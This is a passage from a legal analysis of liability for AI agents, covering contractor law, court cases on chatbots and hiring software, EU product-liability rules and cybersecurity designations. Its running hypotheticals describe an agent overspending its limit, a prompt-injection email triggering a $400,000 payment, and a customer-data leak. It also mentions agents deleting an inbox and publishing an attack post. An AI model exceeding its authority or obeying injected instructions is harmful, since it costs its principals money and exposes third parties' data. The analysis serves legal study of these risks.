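A hirer who chooses a contractor carelessly is liable for that carelessness. Gabison and Xian argue that a company may likewise have been negligent in selection if it picked an unsuitable AI agent without reasonable checks. They think negligent supervision is the better claim when that agent passes part of the job to other AI agents, because the company didn't choose those agents itself. A victim of incident C could ask what the distributor knew about the product before giving it the customer file, but she would still have to prove carelessness.

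Some work is so risky that the hirer has to make sure somebody takes precautions. In the English case *Bower v Peate* (1876), a man hired a builder to pull down his house and dig new foundations. The builder promised to support the house next door but failed to, and the hirer had to pay the neighbour. Letting a model read strangers' email while it can make payments arguably carries a similar built-in danger, since prompt injection is well known. That argument would probably fail in an American court, because the exception as usually stated there covers physical harm, and a $400,000 transfer causes none.

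A person also can't hand over some duties to a contractor. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them carelessly. She had done nothing wrong, but she was liable for the crash because keeping the brakes working remained her duty, whoever repaired them. Statutes create many duties like this. Under EU data protection law, a company that collects personal data generally stays responsible when an outside firm processes the data for it, so a European distributor could not avoid responsibility for incident C by blaming a contractor.

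### The software and the company that supplies it

People who call an AI agent a contractor may mean that the contractor is the software itself, or that it is the vendor, the company that supplies the agent and usually develops it. These two meanings have very different consequences for anyone the agent harms.

Suppose the law treats the software as an independent contractor. A customer whose address leaked in incident C sues the distributor, which replies that a hirer isn't liable for a contractor's wrongs. She then has to sue the program itself. The rule that protects the hirer only makes sense if the contractor has money or insurance, and the program has neither.

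Yao recognizes the problem and puts the liability on the developer or deployer that left the AI agent unconstrained, comparing it to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools. This gives the victim someone to sue. But it is a new rule about the design of AI systems, and a court could adopt it without calling the software a contractor.

If the vendor is the contractor, the ordinary rules work, because the vendor is a company that can buy insurance and decides how its system works. Treating the vendor as a contractor is most convincing when it has undertaken to do a job, for example when a distributor outsources its purchasing to a firm that runs its own AI agents. It is less convincing when the vendor rents out software that the deployer configures and runs. The vendor then looks more like a product manufacturer, whose liability depends on defects.

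### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman wanted meetings, but his AI agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs in Davos. In Yao's retelling of a *New York Times* report from March 2026, the agent spent the night contacting people connected with the event and negotiating with a Swiss businessman.

Calling the AI agent a contractor does little for Heyneman, because the hirer's protection covers torts and his problem was a contract. Many independent contractors are also legal agents who make contracts for their clients. When a lawyer settles a case, for example, the client has to honour the deal if the lawyer had authority to make it, whether or not the lawyer is an employee. Heyneman already had a good argument that the AI agent lacked authority, and it didn't depend on what kind of worker the agent was.

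If a human consultant had signed for Heyneman without authority, the organisers could have claimed their loss from the consultant, because a person who signs for someone else implicitly promises to have the authority to do so. They had no consultant to claim from, so they put pressure on Heyneman.

Yao would examine the log of instructions, messages and approvals to see whether the product gave Heyneman a real chance to check a large commitment before the AI agent made it. If the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, the companies behind it may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given it unlimited authority to pay, he would share the fault. This division seems sensible, though only the part that excuses the user comes from the contractor analogy.

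### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) tested the claim that software is separate from the company that runs it. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said he could apply for the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

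Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This was a strange defence, since companies are routinely liable for what their employees tell customers. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate entity, and called this a remarkable submission. It wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2024). The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, reports that the award was $812.02.

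The airline seems never to have argued that an outside vendor built the chatbot badly, which would have been a better argument. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed it. Blaming a vendor probably wouldn't have changed the result, because a company must take care that the information it publishes to customers is accurate, and the tribunal treated the chatbot's answers as the airline's own words. But the argument would have raised the question of whether the vendor should reimburse the airline.

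### The vendor as legal agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the central claims to proceed. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin read this to cover an outside company that takes over a traditional function of the employer, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses software or people. A spreadsheet vendor is not the employer's legal agent when a manager uses the spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty, because the spreadsheet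 takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin was worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing she described a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out anyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't covered either, nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

The defendant is Workday, a company with assets, and the order treats the tools as Workday's means of doing the work. Suing the vendor doesn't release the employers, because Lin wrote that they can't escape liability by delegating hiring. That makes non-discrimination a duty they can't hand over, although the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the court didn't have to decide how far employers are liable for relying on a vendor's software. Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and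 the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

The order came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for other applicants to join the age claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she has also kept the claims under California law, partly because Workday has its headquarters there.

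More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Such a request usually follows the exchange of evidence, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts then look at the group more closely than they did at first. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

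Workday's main defence is that it did not control hiring. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a spokesperson as saying that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If Workday is right, it is closer to the spreadsheet vendor and the employers are left to answer the claims, but if its software rejected the applicants, Workday had taken over the employers' job of screening them.

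Lin's reasoning may not apply far beyond employment, because it relied on the words "any agent" in particular statutes. A customer suing over incident C would need a privacy law with similar wording.

### Who pays under the contract

When a vendor counts as a contractor, its contract with the deployer usually decides who ultimately bears the loss. In that contract, an indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other side for certain losses, a liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other, and a disclaimer denies responsibility for particular failures.

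The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their vendors. Deployers can ask for indemnities against unauthorised actions, privacy violations and malfunctions. Vendors can respond with disclaimers and liability caps, or make human oversight a condition of the contract. That condition could hurt a deployer badly, because turning off the approval step to save time would breach the contract.

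The law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed the terms of several AI agent platforms. Most had only standard disclaimers and now-common warnings about AI, and few addressed questions of authority or risks specific to AI agents. The firm gives no counts, so this is a rough impression, but it fits the other evidence that vendors' terms favour vendors.

Lathrop GPM also imagines an online software company that uses an AI agent to detect fraud. The agent wrongly flags an honest customer and disables the account, which may put the company in breach of its contract with the customer. Whether the company can recover anything from the agent's vendor depends largely on contract terms that the company may have accepted without negotiating.

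These clauses don't bind outsiders. A customer whose address leaked can sue the distributor whatever its vendor has promised, and a regulator can fine it. An indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay, which is why some deployers require vendors to carry insurance. Whether the deployer is covered for losses at outside providers depends on its own insurance policy.

### Auditing a contractor's work

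A company that uses an outside AI agent often has only part of the record of what the agent did, much as a homeowner doesn't keep a roofer's safety records. An auditor therefore has to rely on the vendor's logs and on reports by third parties that have checked the vendor.

For online services, the usual document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the vendor's security controls and sometimes its controls for availability, confidentiality, privacy or accurate processing. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements. The distributor's financial auditor would probably want one from a vendor whose AI agent pays bills.

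Customers can easily rely too much on these reports. The reports list controls that the customer must operate itself, and the $50,000 limit would probably be one of them. The vendor can also leave its own suppliers out of scope, so a report on a purchasing AI agent may not cover the company that supplies its model. The accountant mostly tests controls such as who can change the software and whether somebody reviews the changes. A vendor could pass those tests and still sell an AI agent that breaks a spending limit once in every thousand orders.

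A deployer can ask for more. After the 2025 ruling in Mobley's case, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers to get documents on how vendors test for bias, and contractual promises about discrimination and data. For AI agents, the distributor would want the vendor's tests of spending limits and a contractual right to the full log after an incident. Yao would make whoever controls the logging keep tamper-evident records, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing. Such records matter in Mobley's case because Workday argues that there is no evidence its software ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim, and a rejected applicant cannot check.

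### Trade licences and bonds

Many American states license building contractors. In California, someone responsible for the firm's work normally has to pass an exam, and the firm must post a $25,000 bond. Under the bond, another company, the surety, promises to pay people the contractor has wronged, up to that amount. The surety can then recover the money from the contractor, so the bond guarantees that there will be something to collect but, unlike the contractor's own insurance, leaves the contractor to bear the loss.

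This approach suits vendors better than an exam for the software would. The firm holds the licence, so the licence survives a change of AI model, and the firm has something to lose if the state revokes it. California's rule also takes little effort to enforce, because an unlicensed builder can't sue for its fee and the customer can even demand back what it has already paid. A similar rule would give AI vendors a strong reason to register, so a regulator wouldn't have to find them all.

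The bond would work less well for AI agents. A careless roofer damages one roof at a time, but a faulty update can harm all of an AI vendor's customers on the same day. If 500 customers had to share a $25,000 bond, each would get $50. The bond would have to grow with the number of customers, or the licence would have to require liability insurance as well.

### The $400,000 order

In incident A, treating the agent as a contractor doesn't change the distributor's position towards the seller of the goods. That position depends on authority, as it did for Heyneman. If the seller reasonably relied on apparent authority, the distributor owes $400,000. If not, the seller would want to claim from whoever signed without authority, but the signer was a program, which can't be sued.

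The category matters more between the distributor and its vendor. Suppose the distributor has to take the goods and can resell them for $250,000, a loss of $150,000. If it had outsourced its purchasing to a firm that promised to keep every order under $50,000, it could claim for breach of that promise without proving carelessness. But if the contract capped the firm's liability at a year's fees, say $60,000, the distributor would bear at least $90,000 of the loss.

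In the original example, though, the distributor bought the AI agent and set the limit itself. The vendor would reply, with good reason, that it supplied software and never agreed to do the purchasing, so the distributor would do better to argue that the product was defective.

The distributor could also accidentally lose its best defence against the seller. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may count as having authorised it, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects this rule to matter for AI agents. If managers learn of the mistake but the warehouse still unloads the goods and the sales team starts selling them, the distributor will probably have to pay the full price.

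## The agent as a software product

Strict liability for defective products would help the distributor, because it could claim compensation from the company that sold it the AI agent without proving carelessness. But people who lose money because of bad software have rarely succeeded with such claims.

### Why software makers rarely pay

Most software comes with a licence that disclaims warranties and limits what the customer can recover, often to the price paid. American courts generally enforce these terms between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction firm used Timberline's program to prepare its bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and the bid was $1.95 million too low because of a bug Timberline already knew about. The Washington Supreme Court still upheld the licence, which capped recovery at the licence fee.

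The licence doesn't bind outsiders, but they still face the economic loss rule, which limits tort claims for purely financial losses. Courts sometimes apply the rule to negligence claims and consistently apply it to product liability claims, according to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025). The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning in a 1986 case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The buyer of a product that doesn't work can bargain for a warranty, and if tort law covered the same losses, contract law "would drown in a sea of tort". This reasoning is reasonable for the distributor, which could at least have asked for better terms, but weak for the customers in incident C, who never dealt with the vendor.

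Software may also not be a product in the legal sense. American product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts have sometimes treated software that supplies information as a service, like an accountant's advice. A vendor that runs an AI agent on its own servers for a monthly fee may not have sold anything. Herbosch nevertheless expects courts to classify AI agents as products, because the developer creates the risk and profits from it, and an injured person would struggle to trace the fault back through the supply chain.

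### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on this question concerns a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. Character Technologies replied that the app was a service, so product liability didn't apply.

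Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. Florida's strict liability rule gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because his claim was about how it worked, not the information in it.

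Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expression within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or any way to report a problem, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the distinction between design and expression is illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, he argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He would never treat intangible things as products. He has a point about chatbots, whose mannerisms consist of words, but his objection is weaker for an AI agent that buys supplies, because a payment isn't an idea. Some AI agents both write and act. If Scott Shambaugh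 sued the developer of the AI agent that attacked him in a blog post, a complaint about the post's words would concern expression, but he could also challenge a design that let the software publish a post about a named person without anyone's approval.

Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. A component maker in Florida is liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially took part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The ruling therefore doesn't make everyone who supplies a model strictly liable for every product built on it, which Goldman fears could happen. But it matters to the few companies whose models run most AI agents, since some of them help their customers build products.

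The defendants agreed to settle before trial in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Clare Duffy of CNN reports that the defendants also settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that weren't immediately available. Like the order in Mobley's case, Conway's ruling came at an early stage, and no appeal court reviewed it. But Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as a sign that courts are extending to AI the design-based reasoning they had used for social media.

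### Proposals to change the American rules

The Biden administration tried to shift more of the cost of insecure software to its makers. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 attributed the problem partly to companies with enough market power to disclaim all liability. The administration asked Congress for a law that would limit those disclaimers and protect companies that followed good security practices. Congress passed no such law, and the Trump administration has since emphasized lighter regulation.

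The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would go further. It would define AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as harm, so it would largely avoid the economic loss rule. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

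The case for such laws is that a developer can fix a flaw once for every customer, while a customer usually can't inspect the software or negotiate the licence. Developers answer that all large programs contain bugs and that criminals cause many of the losses. That is fair up to a point. A developer shouldn't have to pay for every crime that exploits its software, but it should pay when the software lacks basic security.

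John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, objects more broadly that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all the consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are less visible than their harms. Herbosch takes a similar concern seriously, since a driving system that prevents crashes helps people who never paid its developer. But he would rather use insurance schemes or subsidies to cover part of the cost than leave it with victims who couldn't have avoided the harm.

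The stronger objection to covering financial losses is that a single faulty update can hit all of a vendor's customers at once. The same risk undermines small bonds. A law that covered financial losses would probably need a cap, compulsory insurance or both.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so an e-book containing bad advice is not covered. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary, states that the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that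 date. An AI agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification may bring it under the new ones, because the Directive treats the modified version as a new product.

**Who is liable.** The manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or sells one under its own name. A company that rents a model and sells an AI purchasing agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable if the model was a defective component, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A reseller becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

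Deployers are usually not manufacturers unless they develop an AI agent for their own use or substantially modify someone else's product. A substantial modification generally means changing the product's purpose or performance in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that increases the danger. Setting a $50,000 limit wouldn't count, but giving a writing assistant control of a bank account might. The Directive exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which could protect the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw, but not a company that builds the project into a paid product.

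**What counts as a defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety rather than performance, so an AI agent that buys too many staples isn't defective for that reason alone.

Courts must consider a product's foreseeable uses, including some misuse, and whether it can learn after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Poor cybersecurity can be a defect, and a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

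Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. A manufacturer that can send out updates is still in control, and this is true of the manufacturers of nearly every AI agent on the market. Manufacturers may owe less if the victim carelessly failed to install an update. They also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product. It would be hard to use for prompt injection, which is already well known.

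**Proof and disclosure.** Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes the only copies of her family photographs. She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to compile the evidence and present it in a form she can understand.

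The court must presume a defect if the vendor refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, such as some of those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that deletes a whole photo library to save space seems similar.

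If the case is still too technical for the claimant to prove after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. This will help most in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

**Who can claim, and for what.** Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has paid one can take over the claim. The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, except data used even partly for work. It also covers resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. No contract can limit this liability towards the injured person, so a licence like the one that protected Timberline would not limit her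 claim.

### The three incidents under the Directive

Incidents A and B both fall outside the Directive because the distributor is a company and its loss is purely financial. This is so even though the hidden text that triggers a payment in Incident B is the sort of security weakness that can count as a defect. The Directive also stops a manufacturer from reducing its liability because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, which would have helped the distributor greatly if it had been able to claim.

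In incident C, most of the 20,000 customers are presumably people rather than companies, but their data leaked and nobody destroyed it. The European Parliament and Council deliberately distinguished between leaking data and destroying it, and a privacy violation alone can't support a product liability claim. The customers would have to rely on data protection law. If a violent former partner used a leaked address to find and injure one of them, that customer would have suffered a kind of damage that product liability covers, but would still need to show that a defect in the AI agent had caused it.

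The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox is closer to what the Directive covers. If a commercial product did the same in the EU, the inbox's owner could claim for lost private emails, but not for emails also used for work. An owner who could restore everything from a free backup would probably have no financial loss to claim for.

These limits make sense for a law meant to protect people from dangerous products, but they mean the EU's main reform of software liability does little about the harms that business AI agents are most likely to cause.

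### Ordinary error or defect?

Incidents like these can still become disputes about defects, for example if the vendor promised in the contract that its product would have none. Herbosch argues that a harmful output isn't enough to prove a defect, because any AI system will make mistakes if people use it often enough, and each further improvement takes more data and money than the last. The claimant therefore has to show that something was wrong with the product itself.

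American law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the intended design, and its maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A bottle made exactly as intended can still have a design defect, but usually only if the design was unreasonable.

When an AI agent makes a bad decision, it is better to ask whether its design was reasonable than to treat the decision as a manufacturing defect. If the distributor's agent handles 999 orders correctly and gets the thousandth wrong, the single program the vendor supplied has processed all thousand in the way it was built to work. One could instead compare the wrong order to one cracked bottle in a thousand from a factory, and on that view the vendor would pay for every mistake.

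Herbosch thinks flawed training data can be a manufacturing defect. If the product is only the finished model, the data is a raw material, like the steel in a car. If the product includes the training process, the data is part of the design. He finds the case for the first view compelling, but notes that courts haven't settled the matter. The comparison with steel works well for a corrupted file or a batch of mislabelled examples, but less well when the developer used exactly the data it had chosen and the choice was poor, because the model was then built as planned.

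To decide whether a product's design is defective, some courts ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. Those expectations are hard to determine for a new technology, and the developer can influence them through what it tells customers. Other courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Herbosch compares this second test with the Learned Hand formula, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

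In a hypothetical example, a vendor's customers place a million orders a year through its AI agent, which exceeds the spending limit once in every 100,000 orders. Those ten bad orders a year cost $150,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. Ordinary code that blocks any order above the limit would cost $50,000 and prevent nearly all of them, so omitting it looks like a design defect. Retraining the model to halve the error rate would cost $5 million and save $750,000, so the vendor can reasonably decide against it.

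Incident A therefore probably involves a defect if the product had no way to enforce a limit. If it offered a fixed limit and the distributor instead typed "keep each order under $50,000" into the instructions, the fault is mainly the distributor's. Herbosch would hold deployers to a higher standard the more the developer has told them. If the AI agent spends $45,000 with a supplier that then delivers late, the purchase is probably an ordinary error, since no simple check would have caught it and a human buyer could have made the same choice.

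Incident B is harder because nobody can yet fully prevent prompt injection, so being vulnerable to it can't be a defect on its own. A better argument is that the product let an email trigger a $400,000 payment to a new account without asking anyone for approval. Asking about every payment wouldn't work, because, as Herbosch points out, people who see too many warnings stop reading them. A sensible design would ask about new payees and large sums, and for incident C it would ask before sending thousands of customer records to an outside address.

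A vendor could fairly object that these precautions look cheap only in hindsight, since it faced thousands of possible accidents and couldn't build a check for each. The cost should therefore be counted for a whole class of checks, rather than for the one that would have prevented a particular loss. That doesn't make the loss unforeseeable. Herbosch notes that negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and anyone selling a purchasing AI agent can foresee that it might buy too much.

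Herbosch wants developers to keep improving systems that already outperform people, so an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk could still be defective if its developer left out a cheap safeguard. He accepts that victims may struggle to prove a defect in a complex system. The EU's disclosure rules would make this easier, but mostly not for victims whose losses are financial.

### Design records, tests and update history

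An auditor who treats an AI agent as a product examines how the developer built it as well as the transaction that went wrong. The vendor's liability may depend on what it knew and what a fix would have cost, so the auditor would ask for the risk assessment, test results, bug reports and any record of safeguards the developer considered and rejected. In Mortenson's case, the bug reports would have been strong evidence against the vendor, but the licence made them irrelevant.

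An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so one successful rerun proves very little. The auditor should give it the same task thousands of times and report how often it breaks the limit. That rate also supplies the probability in the Hand formula.

The update history should identify the model, instructions and tools in use on the day of the incident. A vendor that rents its model may lack some of this information, because the developer can change or retire the model. Herbosch thinks a careful developer should keep accurate performance logs, especially for systems that learn or receive updates. In the EU, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective.

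Vendors also need to keep these records for years. Under the Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified version. The original model may no longer be available when a claim is brought, so a vendor that hasn't kept its test results would have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

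Most software needs no official approval before sale, but medical devices are an exception. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled device can include a plan for future modifications in its application, and updates that follow the plan don't need a new application. A similar rule for AI agents would keep a licence from becoming meaningless whenever the deployer replaces the model. But a medical device has a stated purpose that a regulator can test it against. A general-purpose agent may both order printer paper and negotiate a lease, so a regulator would first have to decide which of those tasks it was approving.

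## The agent as privileged software

Product liability depends on how a developer designed an AI agent, while computer security specialists start with what the software can access. Privileged software has more access than an ordinary user, so an error or break-in does more damage, and specialists guard it more closely than other programs.

### The American definition of critical software

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity in May 2021, a few months after investigators found that Russian spies had entered federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software. The order required NIST, the US standards agency, to define "critical software", and its definition is close to an official category of privileged software. NIST's *EO-critical software* covers any program that has at least one of five attributes or directly depends on a component that does.

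| Attribute | Does the distributor's AI agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Is designed to run with elevated privilege or manage privileges | Probably not. It can spend money, but it has no administrator's rights. |
| Has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources | Yes if it runs commands on a computer, probably not if it only sends orders through an API. |
| Is designed to control access to data or operational technology (computers that run physical equipment) | No. It uses records but doesn't decide who else may open them. |
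| Performs a function critical to trust | Probably not, if this means security functions. |
| Operates outside of normal trust boundaries with privileged access | Partly. It reads strangers' email while holding payment credentials. |

"Elevated privilege" normally means an administrator's power over a computer system, such as installing programs or creating accounts. The power to spend $400,000 isn't that kind of privilege. Most of the 11 categories NIST gave as examples are security or administration programs, such as operating systems and network monitors, which suggests that "critical to trust" is similarly narrow. The list also includes remote-access tools, which are a closer match for some AI agents.

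The last attribute comes closest to describing an AI agent, which routinely works across the trust boundary between the systems a company controls and those it doesn't. But the attribute also requires privileged access, so the same doubt applies.

The rule about components may settle whether an AI agent counts as critical software. Web browsers are on NIST's list, so an agent that places orders through a built-in browser depends on critical software and is critical too. An agent that sends identical orders through an API may not be. This is odd, because the distributor could lose the same $400,000 either way.

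The definition works best for programs whose access follows from their purpose, such as backup software. It plainly covers an AI agent that installs security patches on company laptops. But developers design AI agents to work with whatever access the deployer provides, so one copy may have a read-only login and another an administrator's password. It would therefore make more sense to classify each deployment than each product.

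### What the designation required

NIST's *Critical Software Definition* (2021) covers only software that the government manages and places no duties on the distributor. *Protecting Critical Software Through Enhanced Security Measures* (2021), from the White House budget office (OMB), gave federal agencies 60 days to identify their critical software and a year to protect the most urgent kinds with measures that NIST had chosen.

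Those measures include giving a unique identity to every service that connects to critical software and closely managing administrators' access, for example by recording all their sessions, according to NIST. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* links the measures to audit logs and to least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Agencies must also be able to restore data from backups at any time. That ability would have helped Summer Yue when OpenClaw deleted her inbox.

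Progress was slow. OMB started with standalone software on agencies' own computers and left cloud software, which includes most AI agents, for later phases. CISA, the US cyber security agency, had 30 days from NIST's definition to publish a list of critical products. Nearly three years later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) still recommended that it do so. GAO confirmed in November 2024 that CISA had published the list.

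OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded two Biden-era memos, from 2022 and 2023, that required agencies to collect vendors' attestations of secure development practices. Agencies may still demand these attestations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The new memo also requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software. It doesn't mention the 2021 instructions on protecting critical software, so those appear to stand.

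### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 instead regulates the manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It covers components sold separately and, as Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, some remote data processing. The Act probably covers an AI agent that a customer installs, but it is less clear whether it covers one that customers use only through the vendor's website.

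The Act sorts products into a default tier, "important" products and "critical" products. Important products are split into Class I and the riskier Class II, which includes firewalls. Hannes Snellman's *Important products with digital elements* lists browsers, password managers, operating systems and "privileged access management software" among the Class I products. The last term means software that controls who gets privileged access, such as a vault for administrators' passwords, rather than software that has such access itself, like the distributor's AI agent.

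A product's tier depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features it needs to serve its purpose. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that each product has only one core functionality and that extra functions don't change its tier. CMS, a law firm, puts a general-purpose e-commerce application in the default tier, and a purchasing AI agent probably belongs there too, even if it contains a browser. Under NIST's rule about components, the result would be the opposite.

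Some AI agents fall into Class I. The European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) explicitly includes browsers with AI agent integration. Class I also covers general-purpose virtual assistants in smart homes, which Alston & Bird describes as products that take requests in ordinary language and have access to other services. The same model could therefore be subject to stricter rules in a browser than in a program that pays a company's bills. That makes sense for a cybersecurity law, because millions of people use browsers to open untrusted pages, but a product's class indicates little about how much money an AI agent can lose.

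Manufacturers can assess default products themselves. They can do the same for Class I products if they fully follow the EU's official technical standards or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise, a Class I product must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Class II products always need outside assessment or certification.

Most of this isn't compulsory yet. The product descriptions have been in force since 21 December 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act*, but the main duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, cybersecurity will be a condition for selling digital products in Europe, according to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

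The duty to report security problems took effect on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and 72 hours to send a full notification. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due within a month.

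It isn't clear how this applies to incident B. Prompt injection is a weakness that attackers exploit, so the vendor may have to report the fraudster's email within a day of hearing about it. But prompt injection has no complete fix, so if each successful email counted as a new vulnerability, vendors would have to file reports constantly. If no successful email counted, the authorities would never hear of attacks like this one.

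Long-term support could be another problem. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a complaint that developers will have to provide free security updates for at least five years. That is hard to promise when the vendor rents its model from another company.

### Five kinds of risk

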